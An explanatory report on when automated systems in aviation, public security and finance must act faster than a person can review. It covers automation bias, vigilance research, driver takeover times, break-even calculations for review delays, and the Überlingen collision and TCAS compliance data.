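# Automated decisions with no time for human review in aviation, public security and finance

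## Human review and what it means to do without it

In May 2016, a student pilot of the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in his F-16, and the jet fell out of control from 17,000 feet in full afterburner, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point of recovery*. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed "recover", but the student could not respond. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright, climbed and levelled off by itself, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*.

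Software triggered that manoeuvre under conditions that engineers had fixed years earlier. No person approved it or could have done so. Similar decisions occur elsewhere in aviation, in public security and in finance. Stadium guards may have seconds to stop a drone, and a broker's software has microseconds to block a faulty order. Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines what a machine proposes or does and has the power to change it.

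Engineers usually sort such systems by where the person stands relative to the machine's loop of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system does nothing until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene before the effect. Some simple examples:

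| | Aviation | Policing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A flight computer proposes a new route and the pilot accepts it | Face recognition software proposes a match and an officer decides whether to act on it | Software proposes freezing an account and a bank employee approves |
| On the loop | The autopilot flies while the pilots watch the instruments | A police drone flies a set route while an officer watches and can call it back | An algorithm trades while a trader watches and can shut it off |
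| Out of the loop | A fighter pulls out of a dive while its pilot is unconscious | A jammer on automatic cuts a drone's radio link the moment it crosses a set line | A broker's software blocks a faulty order before it reaches the exchange |

In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) recommend a human in the loop for separate decisions with long pauses between them, such as planning a trajectory. They prefer a human on the loop where a person may be too slow to approve every step. Leaving the human out of the loop may suit cases where regular communication with an operator is impossible, as with a distant spacecraft. The human was also out of the loop in the F-16 case, but there the radio worked and the instructor was speaking over it.

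Whether a person is on the loop or out of it depends more on the situation than on the equipment. A conscious F-16 pilot is on the loop because they can override the automatic recovery, but the unconscious student was out of the loop with the same software. An operator with a stop button and half a second to reach it is also out of the loop, whatever their title.

### When a person can decide

People can decide about an automated action beforehand, by limiting what the system may do; during the action, by approving or stopping it; and afterwards, by correcting the result. Lack of time rules out only the decision during the action. In the F-16 case, the developers had ranked the software's requirements long before the flight: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order. The instructor did not know at first whether the student or the software had pulled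 the jet out, and learned the answer afterwards from a review of the cockpit video.

People influence a machine's decision from months beforehand, when they conceive and train the system, to the seconds in which the situation unfolds. Söffker and Shyshova (2025) argue in *Reliability or ethics* that anyone who approves of a decision only because a person took the final step ignores all the earlier human influence, and that even a decision by AI alone reflects a great deal of human design.

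An engineer who sets an automated system's rules in advance decides about a class of cases, not the particular case that a person on the spot would judge. For example, whoever sets the threshold at which a jammer cuts a drone's radio link cannot know that one day the drone will be over a packed stand. People who decide afterwards have far more of the facts, but by then some of the harm may be beyond repair, as when an aircraft has crashed. Other errors can be reversed, such as when a bank releases a payment that its software wrongly blocked.

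Some writers use a fourth term for people who work only before and after the automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance.

### Too little time, or too many decisions

Human review during the action fails for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes a single decision leaves too little time for review, and extra staff don't help. Ten instructors on the radio would have done the student no more good than one. In other cases there is enough time for each decision, but too few people to make them all. Hiring more people or sending them fewer alerts helps in these cases, even if the organisation describes the problem as a lack of time.

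Söffker and Shyshova report an experiment in which people had to recognise objects in road traffic under a time limit. Participants working without AI had an error probability of about 0.15 when they had 6 or 8 seconds, and 0.20 when they had 5. These figures suggest that a little more time reduces errors but does not come close to eliminating them.

The better evidence on the volume problem comes from airports. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study of baggage screeners at an international airport. One group of 22 inspected X-ray images for up to 60 minutes at a stretch, while 19 others kept to the 20 minutes that European rules allow. Together they judged 436,512 images. The airport's software had inserted fictional weapons or explosives into some of them, so the researchers knew what the screeners missed. Screeners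 on the long sessions found a steady share of these threats at low and average loads. At high load they sped up, and found fewer of the threats as the session went on.

An earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues cite puts numbers on the drop: when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate went from 94% to 87% within half an hour. That threshold works out at eleven seconds per bag, while *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* gives 3 to 5 seconds as the average inspection time when passenger flow is high. So time for the single bag was probably not the main trouble. The unbroken stream was. (The effect is modest, though. In the four-month study all the measured conditions together explained 1.8% of the variance in hit rate, and differences between individual screeners explained 9.9%.)

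Typical decision times in these fields differ by a factor of about a hundred million. The table gives rough orders of magnitude. Detection and action take up part of each span, so less time is left for the decision itself.

| Decision | Typical time | Can a person review it in the moment? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an order on its way to an exchange | Microseconds | No |
| Approving or declining a card payment | Tenths of a second | No |
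| Pulling a fighter out of a steep dive | A few seconds | Only a pilot who is awake and alert |
| Judging one X-ray image at a busy checkpoint | 3 to 5 seconds | Yes, if the queue allows |
| Sending a patrol car to an emergency call | Minutes | Yes |

### Fixed rules and learned components

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions written by engineers, such as to roll upright and pull up if the predicted flight path meets the ground. An inspector can read the rule, and a test pilot can fly up to the point where it triggers. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Hobbs and Li similarly define machine learning as the use of computer systems that learn and adapt without explicit instructions by drawing inferences from patterns in data. An engineer can inspect every weight in a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) and still not know what the network will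 do in an untested case.

Most systems that organisations now allow to act alone follow fixed rules. One example is the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, which Hobbs and Li state uses no machine learning or neural network. The main exception is fraud scoring of card payments, which commonly includes a learned component.

The F-16 system's record is therefore evidence for a human-readable rule, but it provides very little evidence about a neural network trained to do the same job. Aircraft designers guard against broken parts by installing three or four copies that vote, but Hobbs and Li doubt that this is the best protection for AI, which can be brittle and fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ways. Identical copies of one network would presumably all make the same mistake.

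In the near term, they expect run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor replaces a complex controller's command when that command would take the system out of a safe region. Civil avionics has to meet a strict standard, a catastrophic fault rate of about one in a billion.

### Why a person who is present may review nothing

A person can sit at the console with the authority to stop the system and still not review its decisions. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alarm sounded (an error of omission).

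Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors of commission in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. In each of ten rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random and supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

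Members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of those trials, and cadets in 3.9%. Rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake. Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference between the groups. A simpler explanation is that the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment, because they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance.

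The design probably also understates the problem in a real control room, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while an operator facing a new alert usually has no earlier opinion to defend.

Researchers have not settled how common automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the positive results came from paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. Effort also seems to matter. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

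*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that research is divided on whether time pressure makes these errors worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more of them with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. So the rarer a machine's mistakes are, the less likely it is that someone is checking when one happens.

The other cause is fading attention. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research since then. Psychologists still disagree about whether watchers become less able to tell a signal from noise, less willing to report a doubtful one, or less likely to keep looking.

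In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested how well people stay vigilant while supervising a machine. For 40 minutes, 22 young adults in a simulated automated car watched vehicles stopped at intersections and pressed a button when one was in a dangerous position, a hazard the car's automation could not detect. By the end they spotted 30% fewer hazards than at the start (*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018) and reacted more slowly. The sample was small, but a later experiment also found a decline. Rice University's *Warning* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes, and that even in the first ten minutes drivers caught about 88% of hazards at best.

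The decline is not universal. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women. Even after reading the mammograms of as many as 200 women in a row without a real break, the specialists missed no more cancers than at the start, and they raised fewer false alarms. This is probably because they worked at their own pace and rested when they chose, whereas someone supervising an automatic system cannot choose when the critical event comes.

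People monitoring a system can miss a great deal even when their performance doesn't decline over time. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator, with an experimenter sitting behind them. The pilots had to call out assigned altitudes during descents. They missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and did not get worse over flight segments that averaged 16.5 minutes. They made 82% of the callouts when nothing else occupied them, but only 42% when they were talking or handling equipment. When asked at intervals what they were thinking about, they reported something unrelated to the flight 36% of the time.

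These pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, so inexperience does not explain the misses. Telling people to concentrate is unlikely to help much. Mackworth urged his watchers to be especially attentive, and it had no effect, but a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline.

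## How to tell whether there is time for a person

Available time is what remains for a decision once detecting the danger and carrying out the action have taken their share:

available time = time until harm is unavoidable − detection time − time the action needs

The time available runs from when the danger arises to the last moment when a completed action would still help. Suppose a drone crosses a line 300 metres from a packed stand, flying towards it at 15 metres per second. It will be over the crowd in 20 seconds, and bringing it down after that would drop it on people. If the sensors take 6 seconds to detect and identify the drone, and the jammer takes 4 seconds to bring it down, a guard has 10 seconds to decide.

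If the line is only 150 metres out, the drone arrives in 10 seconds. Detection and jamming together still take 10 seconds, so halving the distance leaves the guard no time, rather than half as much. For the same reason, a faster sensor or a line further out usually helps more than a quicker guard.

Human review is feasible only if even a slow reviewer can finish in the available time. A reasonable standard is the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 out of 100 reviews finish. If the designer plans for the average review time instead, many reviews, often nearly half, will come too late. Even at the 95th percentile, one review in twenty is late, so the designer must also decide what the system does when no answer arrives in time.

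The situation must also stay much the same while the person decides. If an operator takes eight seconds to approve an avoiding turn, the aircraft is no longer in the position for which the turn was calculated.

### Noticing, understanding, choosing and acting

A reviewer has to notice that something needs a decision, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. Reaction tests measure how fast people respond when there is almost nothing to understand. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for delays in the screen and mouse. Noticing the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took most of the rest.

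Having to choose between responses more than doubles reaction time. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) describes a companion test, given on the same day, in which 1,466 adults pressed one mouse button for a blue P and the other for an orange P or an F of either colour. They averaged 550 milliseconds and pressed the wrong button 6.5% of the time. The youngest group averaged 472 milliseconds and the oldest, aged 59 to 65, averaged 590.

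The standard deviation was 72 milliseconds between people's average times and 162 milliseconds between one person's times on different trials. Quick people are therefore sometimes slow too, which limits the benefit of hiring them. With both kinds of variation included, the 95th percentile is between 0.8 and 0.9 seconds, depending on the shape of the distribution.

Outside the laboratory, people spend much more of their response time understanding the situation. Most of the measurements come from drivers whose automated car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. A meta-analysis it cites collected 520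 takeover cases from earlier studies and found an average time of 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Each value in that range is the average for a group of drivers in one test condition, so individual drivers vary more than the range suggests. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) draws on the same meta-analysis, and only one of its values, 19.79 seconds, exceeds 8.7 seconds. But these averages don't show what share of drivers are ready within nine seconds. In an experiment without time pressure, individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

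Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, which an average doesn't show. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail, the 95th percentile is about 7.8 seconds. On that assumption, a car that gave these drivers 5 seconds, which is more than their average, would still give roughly three in ten of them too little time.

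The time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready changes little between situations, but the time they need to work out what is going on varies. Young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Drivers also take longer when the car gives them longer, so times measured in emergencies are a poor guide to relaxed handovers, and vice versa. Liang and colleagues found that drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while drivers who get a request very early may dismiss it as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer.

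Much of this research uses driving simulators, and results from real cars can be quite different. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. This short time may reflect the drivers more than the cars, since professional test drivers presumably expect trouble.

Takeover time ends with the driver's first input, when the danger may still be growing. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars controlled steering and speed while the driver supervised. Such systems generally rely on learned components to recognise lanes and vehicles. Nobody told the drivers when to intervene. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres, such as turns and lane changes, which left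 6,206.

In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. The researchers measured the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5% of cases, its lowest value was smaller in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The handover did not necessarily cause the decline, because these cars were already closing in. But the decline does show that a correction takes time to work, and that time is part of the action in the formula.

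### The delays that regulators assume for pilots

Certification engineers need a figure for how long a pilot takes to respond when an autopilot fails. In the United States, they can take it from *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on approving autopilots and related rule-based systems. The guidance separates the time a pilot needs to recognise the failure from the further time before the pilot starts to correct it.

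| Phase of flight | Recognition | Reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | At least 1 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring | At least 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Approach | At least 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | At least 1 s | None | 1 s |

Test pilots wait out these delays before they begin to recover, to show whether the aircraft can survive when a pilot reacts that slowly. Designers assume that pilots will respond within five seconds when a collision avoidance system orders them to climb or descend. The regulation behind the guidance is vaguer and assumes only that the pilot begins to act "within a reasonable period of time" (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations).

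The evidence for the FAA's figures is weak. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), written by a working group of an aircraft manufacturers' association, summarises what an international panel of aviation authorities found after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. The panel could not identify any studies supporting the figures. It found several FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of active airline pilots also found much longer delays than the guidance gives, even for events the pilots expected.

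The panel also objected that manufacturers, including Boeing, seem to have assumed from the test procedure that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on an ordinary flight is not expecting a fault.

Werfelman (2023) reports in *Managing the Unexpected* that airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. The study was small, so the factor of two is only a rough guide. Better figures are hard to get. A researcher at MITRE, a non-profit that runs the FAA's research centre, says the industry has never had broad measures of what happens when safety problems arise on commercial flights, and that simulators lack the pressure of real flights.

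After the crashes, the US Congress passed a law that bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner with 30 or more seats unless the manufacturer has designed it around realistic pilot response times. These times must come from test data, analysis or another technical method, and reflect the scientific consensus. The requirement takes effect only once the FAA issues related regulations. GAMA recommends that manufacturers develop a method for measuring representative pilots' response times, including the effect of surprise.

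### Why a stop button does not help below one second

A stop button is a safeguard only if the operator can see the danger, judge it and press the button before the harm occurs. A slow responder takes 0.8 to 0.9 seconds just to choose between two known responses in a task where a new letter appears about every second and their finger is already on the button. An operator in a control room also needs time to work out what the alert means, and more time passes while the signal reaches the machine and the machine stops.

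An operator who presses the button at every alert without thinking is not reviewing the alerts, even if they respond within the one-second limit. They could do so easily, since a simple reaction takes about a quarter of a second. A machine could follow the same rule faster and would never miss an alert through inattention.

The button is more useful against a long series of actions. If trading software would otherwise send faulty orders for ten minutes, an operator who stops it after 20 seconds prevents about 97% of them. So it matters whether one applies the formula to a single action or to the whole series. A firm may have no time to review one order but plenty of time to notice that its software has gone wrong. It still needs a separate safeguard against the damage the software can do before someone stops it.

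### When a review is worth the delay

Even when there is enough time for a review, the delay may do more harm than the review prevents. Suppose a system that acts at once takes the wrong action in 2% of cases, and each wrong action causes 10 units of harm, an average of 0.2 units per case. Review prevents half of the wrong actions, which reduces harm by 0.1 units per case. Each second of delay causes 0.05 units of harm in the 98% of cases where the danger is real, an average of 0.049 units per case. Review therefore reduces total harm only if it takes less than 0.1 / 0.049, or about 2 seconds.

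In general:

break-even delay = (share of wrong actions × share that review prevents × cost of a wrong action) / (share of real cases × cost of one second's delay)

Two seconds would be enough to press one of two buttons, but the average driver needs longer than that to take over a car, so in this example the system should usually act at once.

The result depends heavily on the loss from a wrong action. If the loss is 100 units, review is worth up to 20 seconds of delay, and at 1,000 units it is worth more than three minutes. Only the loss that remains after someone corrects the mistake counts, which is all of it if the mistake is irreversible. If a bank can recover 80% of the loss by releasing a wrongly blocked payment, the loss falls from 10 units to 2, and review is worthwhile only if it finishes within 0.4 seconds.

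Reviewers will also block some right actions by mistake. There are 49 right actions for every wrong one in this example, so reviewers with even a small error rate would block many right ones.

| Case | Longest review that pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0 s |
| Reviewers also block 0.5% of right actions, at 10 units each | 1.0 s |
| Reviewers block 1% of right actions, at 10 units each | 0.04 s |
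| Reviewers block 2% of right actions, at 10 units each | Review never pays |
| Wrong actions cost 1,000 units; reviewers block 1% of right actions, at 10 units each | 202 s |
| Wrong actions and wrong blocks both cost 1,000 units; reviewers block 1% of right actions | 4 s |

An error rate of 1% is optimistic for a hard task. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared trained reviewers with experts on 397 advertising accounts that hijackers might have taken over. The reviewers agreed with the experts 84% of the time. They caught about half of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flagged about 7% of the legitimate ones, a rate calculated from the published figures. The cases were deliberately difficult, so reviewers would presumably do better on an ordinary mix. Still, in the original example, a 7% error rate would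 cause nearly seven times as much harm as the review prevents.

The last two rows of the table matter for defence and policing. When only a wrong action would be disastrous, as when a false alarm could lead to a shooting, it makes sense to wait minutes for careful review, and the reviewers' own mistakes make little difference. When holding back could be just as disastrous, as with an armed drone heading for a crowd, it makes sense to wait only a few seconds for the same reviewers.

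The calculation assumes that every second of delay does the same harm, but near the point where harm becomes unavoidable, one more second can remove the last chance to prevent it. A designer should therefore first check whether there is time for a review, and use the calculation only if there is. The calculation also averages over many cases. Someone who believes a wrongful death cannot be weighed against other outcomes will want a fixed limit on how often the system may cause one, which the break-even point does not provide.

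### When alerts arrive faster than people can review them

So far we have assumed that a reviewer is free whenever an alert arrives. Now suppose a system produces 600 alerts an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review. That is 18,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to keep five reviewers busy without a break.

Five reviewers would keep up if alerts came at even intervals and every review took exactly 30 seconds. In practice, alerts come in bursts and some take longer to review than others. Reviewers cannot recover the time they spend idle during lulls, so the queue tends to grow without limit. With four reviewers, it grows faster and more predictably, by 120 alerts an hour, or 960 over an eight-hour shift.

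Adding reviewers shortens the wait considerably. The table uses the standard formula for call centres, which assumes alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around the average.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait | 95th percentile of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 83% | 18 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 71% | 5 s | 28 s |
| 8 | 63% | 2 s | 12 s |

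The time an alert waits for a reviewer also counts against the time available. If the system has to act on an alert within a minute, six reviewers are not enough. Although the average wait and the average review add up to only 48 seconds, more than one alert in twenty would wait over a minute before anyone opened it.

The wait is short because the eight reviewers are idle more than a third of the time. A manager who thinks they are underused and cuts that idle time brings them closer to being overloaded like the airport screeners.

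Reducing the number of alerts has the same effect as hiring more reviewers. At 400 alerts an hour, five reviewers would be busy only two-thirds of the time. The usual way to reduce alerts is to raise the threshold for issuing one, but the system then misses more real cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reviewers were catching before the change, because alerts that wait past their deadline don't protect anyone either.

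### The machine's own delay

Software also has to finish within the available time, and its average speed is a poor guide to whether it will. Suppose a program checks 1,000 orders per second and misses its deadline once in 100,000 checks. It may be fast on average and still be late about once every 100 seconds. If a system must always act on time, engineers therefore need an upper limit on the delay. For a simple fixed-rule program, they can often calculate this limit because they know the longest sequence of steps it can take.

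The running time of a language-model agent is much harder to bound, because a language model chooses what to look up at each step and the number of steps depends on what it finds. Palma and colleagues, who work at Meta, measured the delays in a two-stage system for detecting hijacked advertising accounts. In the first stage, an agent uses software tools to gather evidence, such as the age of a web domain or whether payments look unusual. The second stage turns that evidence into a verdict, using rules that an algorithm derived from labelled cases. Both stages contain learned components, but people can read the second stage's rules.

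The decision stage took 21 milliseconds, and 99% of its decisions finished within 25 milliseconds. The agent took an average of 175 seconds over 330 reviews, about 8,000 times as long as the decision stage.

A faster language model would not close this gap, because the agent wrote only about 740 tokens (word fragments) per review and spent most of its time waiting for one tool after another. Running the tools in parallel would help more, but not enough for decisions that take less than a second. Even if every tool returned its results instantly, a model producing 200 tokens per second would need almost four seconds to write 740 tokens.

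The slowest reviews probably take far longer than average. A typical review involved one tool call and the mean was 3.6, but one review in a hundred needed about 16. If time grows in proportion to the number of calls, such a review takes around 13 minutes. The system stops the agent after 25 steps but does not limit how long each step takes.

The 21-millisecond decision stage can't start until it has the agent's evidence, so a new case still takes about three minutes, which is too slow for approving card payments. An operator could have the agent examine accounts in advance and store the results for the decision stage to look up. But that evidence would be old, so an account hijacked an hour ago would still look legitimate.

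## Collision warnings that pilots must obey

When two airliners are on course to collide, software decides how they should avoid each other. International rules require the pilots to follow its instructions, so although a human is formally in the loop, the pilots exercise very little judgement.

The software is part of TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) describes it as mandatory worldwide on all large passenger and cargo aircraft. It follows fixed rules and contains no learned component.

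### From radio signal to order

About once a second, a TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the unit calculates the distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. The antenna measures direction only roughly, so TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend but never to turn.

The unit then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Two jets 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 48 seconds. This estimate fails when two aircraft drift together slowly, because they can be very close while the calculated time is still long, so the unit also warns when the distance falls below a set minimum. In either case, the software checks whether the aircraft will be at similar altitudes when they meet.

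At cruising altitude, pilots hear a traffic alert about 48 seconds before closest approach, so they can look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible order. At about 35 seconds they get a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. Both times are shorter at lower altitudes, and TCAS gives no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at roughly 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's pilots had heard a traffic alert but were too low to get a resolution advisory.

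The software calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if the pilot climbed and if the pilot descended, and generally chooses the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the mildest order in that direction that still gives enough separation, which is often to level off.

If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first unit to choose a direction sends its choice to the other by radio, and the other must choose the opposite. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one changes. The units recalculate every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an order if the other aircraft does something unexpected.

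### What a late response costs

TCAS times its orders for pilots who start to manoeuvre within five seconds. According to Londner and Moss, it is also designed for pilots who accelerate vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. In the standard pilot model, the response to a changed order is faster and stronger, at 2.5 seconds and 0.35 g.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) calculate in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* that a level aircraft accelerating at 0.25 g takes 3.1 seconds to reach the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. It then gains 25 feet every second, so each second of delay leaves it 25 feet lower than it would have been.

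Suppose two level aircraft are at the same altitude, one of them gets an order to climb 25 seconds before they meet, and the other does nothing:

| Pilot starts to climb after | Vertical separation when they meet |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 461 ft |
| 10 s | 336 ft |
| 15 s | 211 ft |
| 20 s | 86 ft |

Analysts count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A pilot who takes 20 seconds to check a collision warning before obeying it loses nearly all the protection it offered, even if the check is correct.

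### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, with a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, records that all 71 died. Many of the passengers were schoolchildren going on holiday.

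The two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles in good visibility, both at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling the airspace from two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians were working on the radar and telephone systems that night, so the controller's screen showed no conflict warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him, but could not get through.

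| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
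| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system said "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* confirms that TCAS had coordinated its orders to the two aircraft and that only the Boeing's crew followed theirs.

The Boeing and the Tupolev collided because one crew obeyed its collision warning and the other obeyed the controller. Either order alone would probably have been enough to keep them apart. Both aircraft had descended 1,110 feet when they hit each other, so if either had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

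Pilots at the time did not all learn the same rule. In Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a pilot recalls that American crews had always given TCAS priority over the controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international procedures ambiguous, so that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators criticized Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, most broadly, and it accepted that it had not properly run its controller training and safety management.

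### Why the machine has priority

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, later made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

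The rule excludes the controller because a controller's instruction can break the coordination between the two aircraft. A TCAS unit also updates its estimate every second, whereas a controller sees positions several seconds old and has to find a gap on the radio. A controller may have information that TCAS lacks, such as where a third aircraft is going, but has no time to weigh it against an order the pilots are already following.

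The rule that controllers must not contradict an advisory would not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The controller gave his first instruction seven seconds before the advisories were issued, and repeated it before anyone had told him about them. The pilots' duty to follow an advisory would have prevented the collision, because it required the Tupolev's crew to climb despite his instructions. The rule for controllers helps mainly when a crew reports an advisory promptly.

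Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1 of TCAS II is better at detecting when one aircraft is moving against its order, and can then reverse the other aircraft's order. In a case like Überlingen, the Boeing could have received an order to climb.

Pilots still have a little discretion. Londner and Moss note that US crews may decline an advisory if they believe following it would jeopardise the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. The second exception can lead to mistakes, because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

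### How often pilots comply

Requiring pilots to obey advisories does not guarantee that they will. Michalski and Drozdowski, of EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, examined twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and include the advisories, because aircraft transponders send these to the ground. The researchers selected 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond.

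Pilots' responses were judged in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with a fixed target. Method B allows the pilot 5 seconds to react, then checks whether the vertical speed has changed as fast as it would at an acceleration of 0.25 g. Neither method covers advisories that only forbid certain vertical speeds, because the radar data don't show which speeds are forbidden.

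| Response after 8 seconds | Method A (1,032 advisories) | Method B (894 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The 34% figure for responses in the opposite direction is probably too high. Most of these cases involved orders to level off, and the aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average when the order came. If a pilot responded exactly as TCAS is designed for, a climb of 2,100 feet per minute would slow to about 650 after 8 seconds. The aircraft would still be climbing, so Method A would count it as moving in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that Method A overcounts, and say that only data recorded on board could show which method is better.

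Method B is fairer to the pilots, but even by this method they were following only 30% of climb orders and 34% of descend orders after 8 seconds. More time didn't help much. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb order by 8 seconds, 13 no longer needed to at 12 seconds because the conflict was over, and none of the other 22 was following the order.

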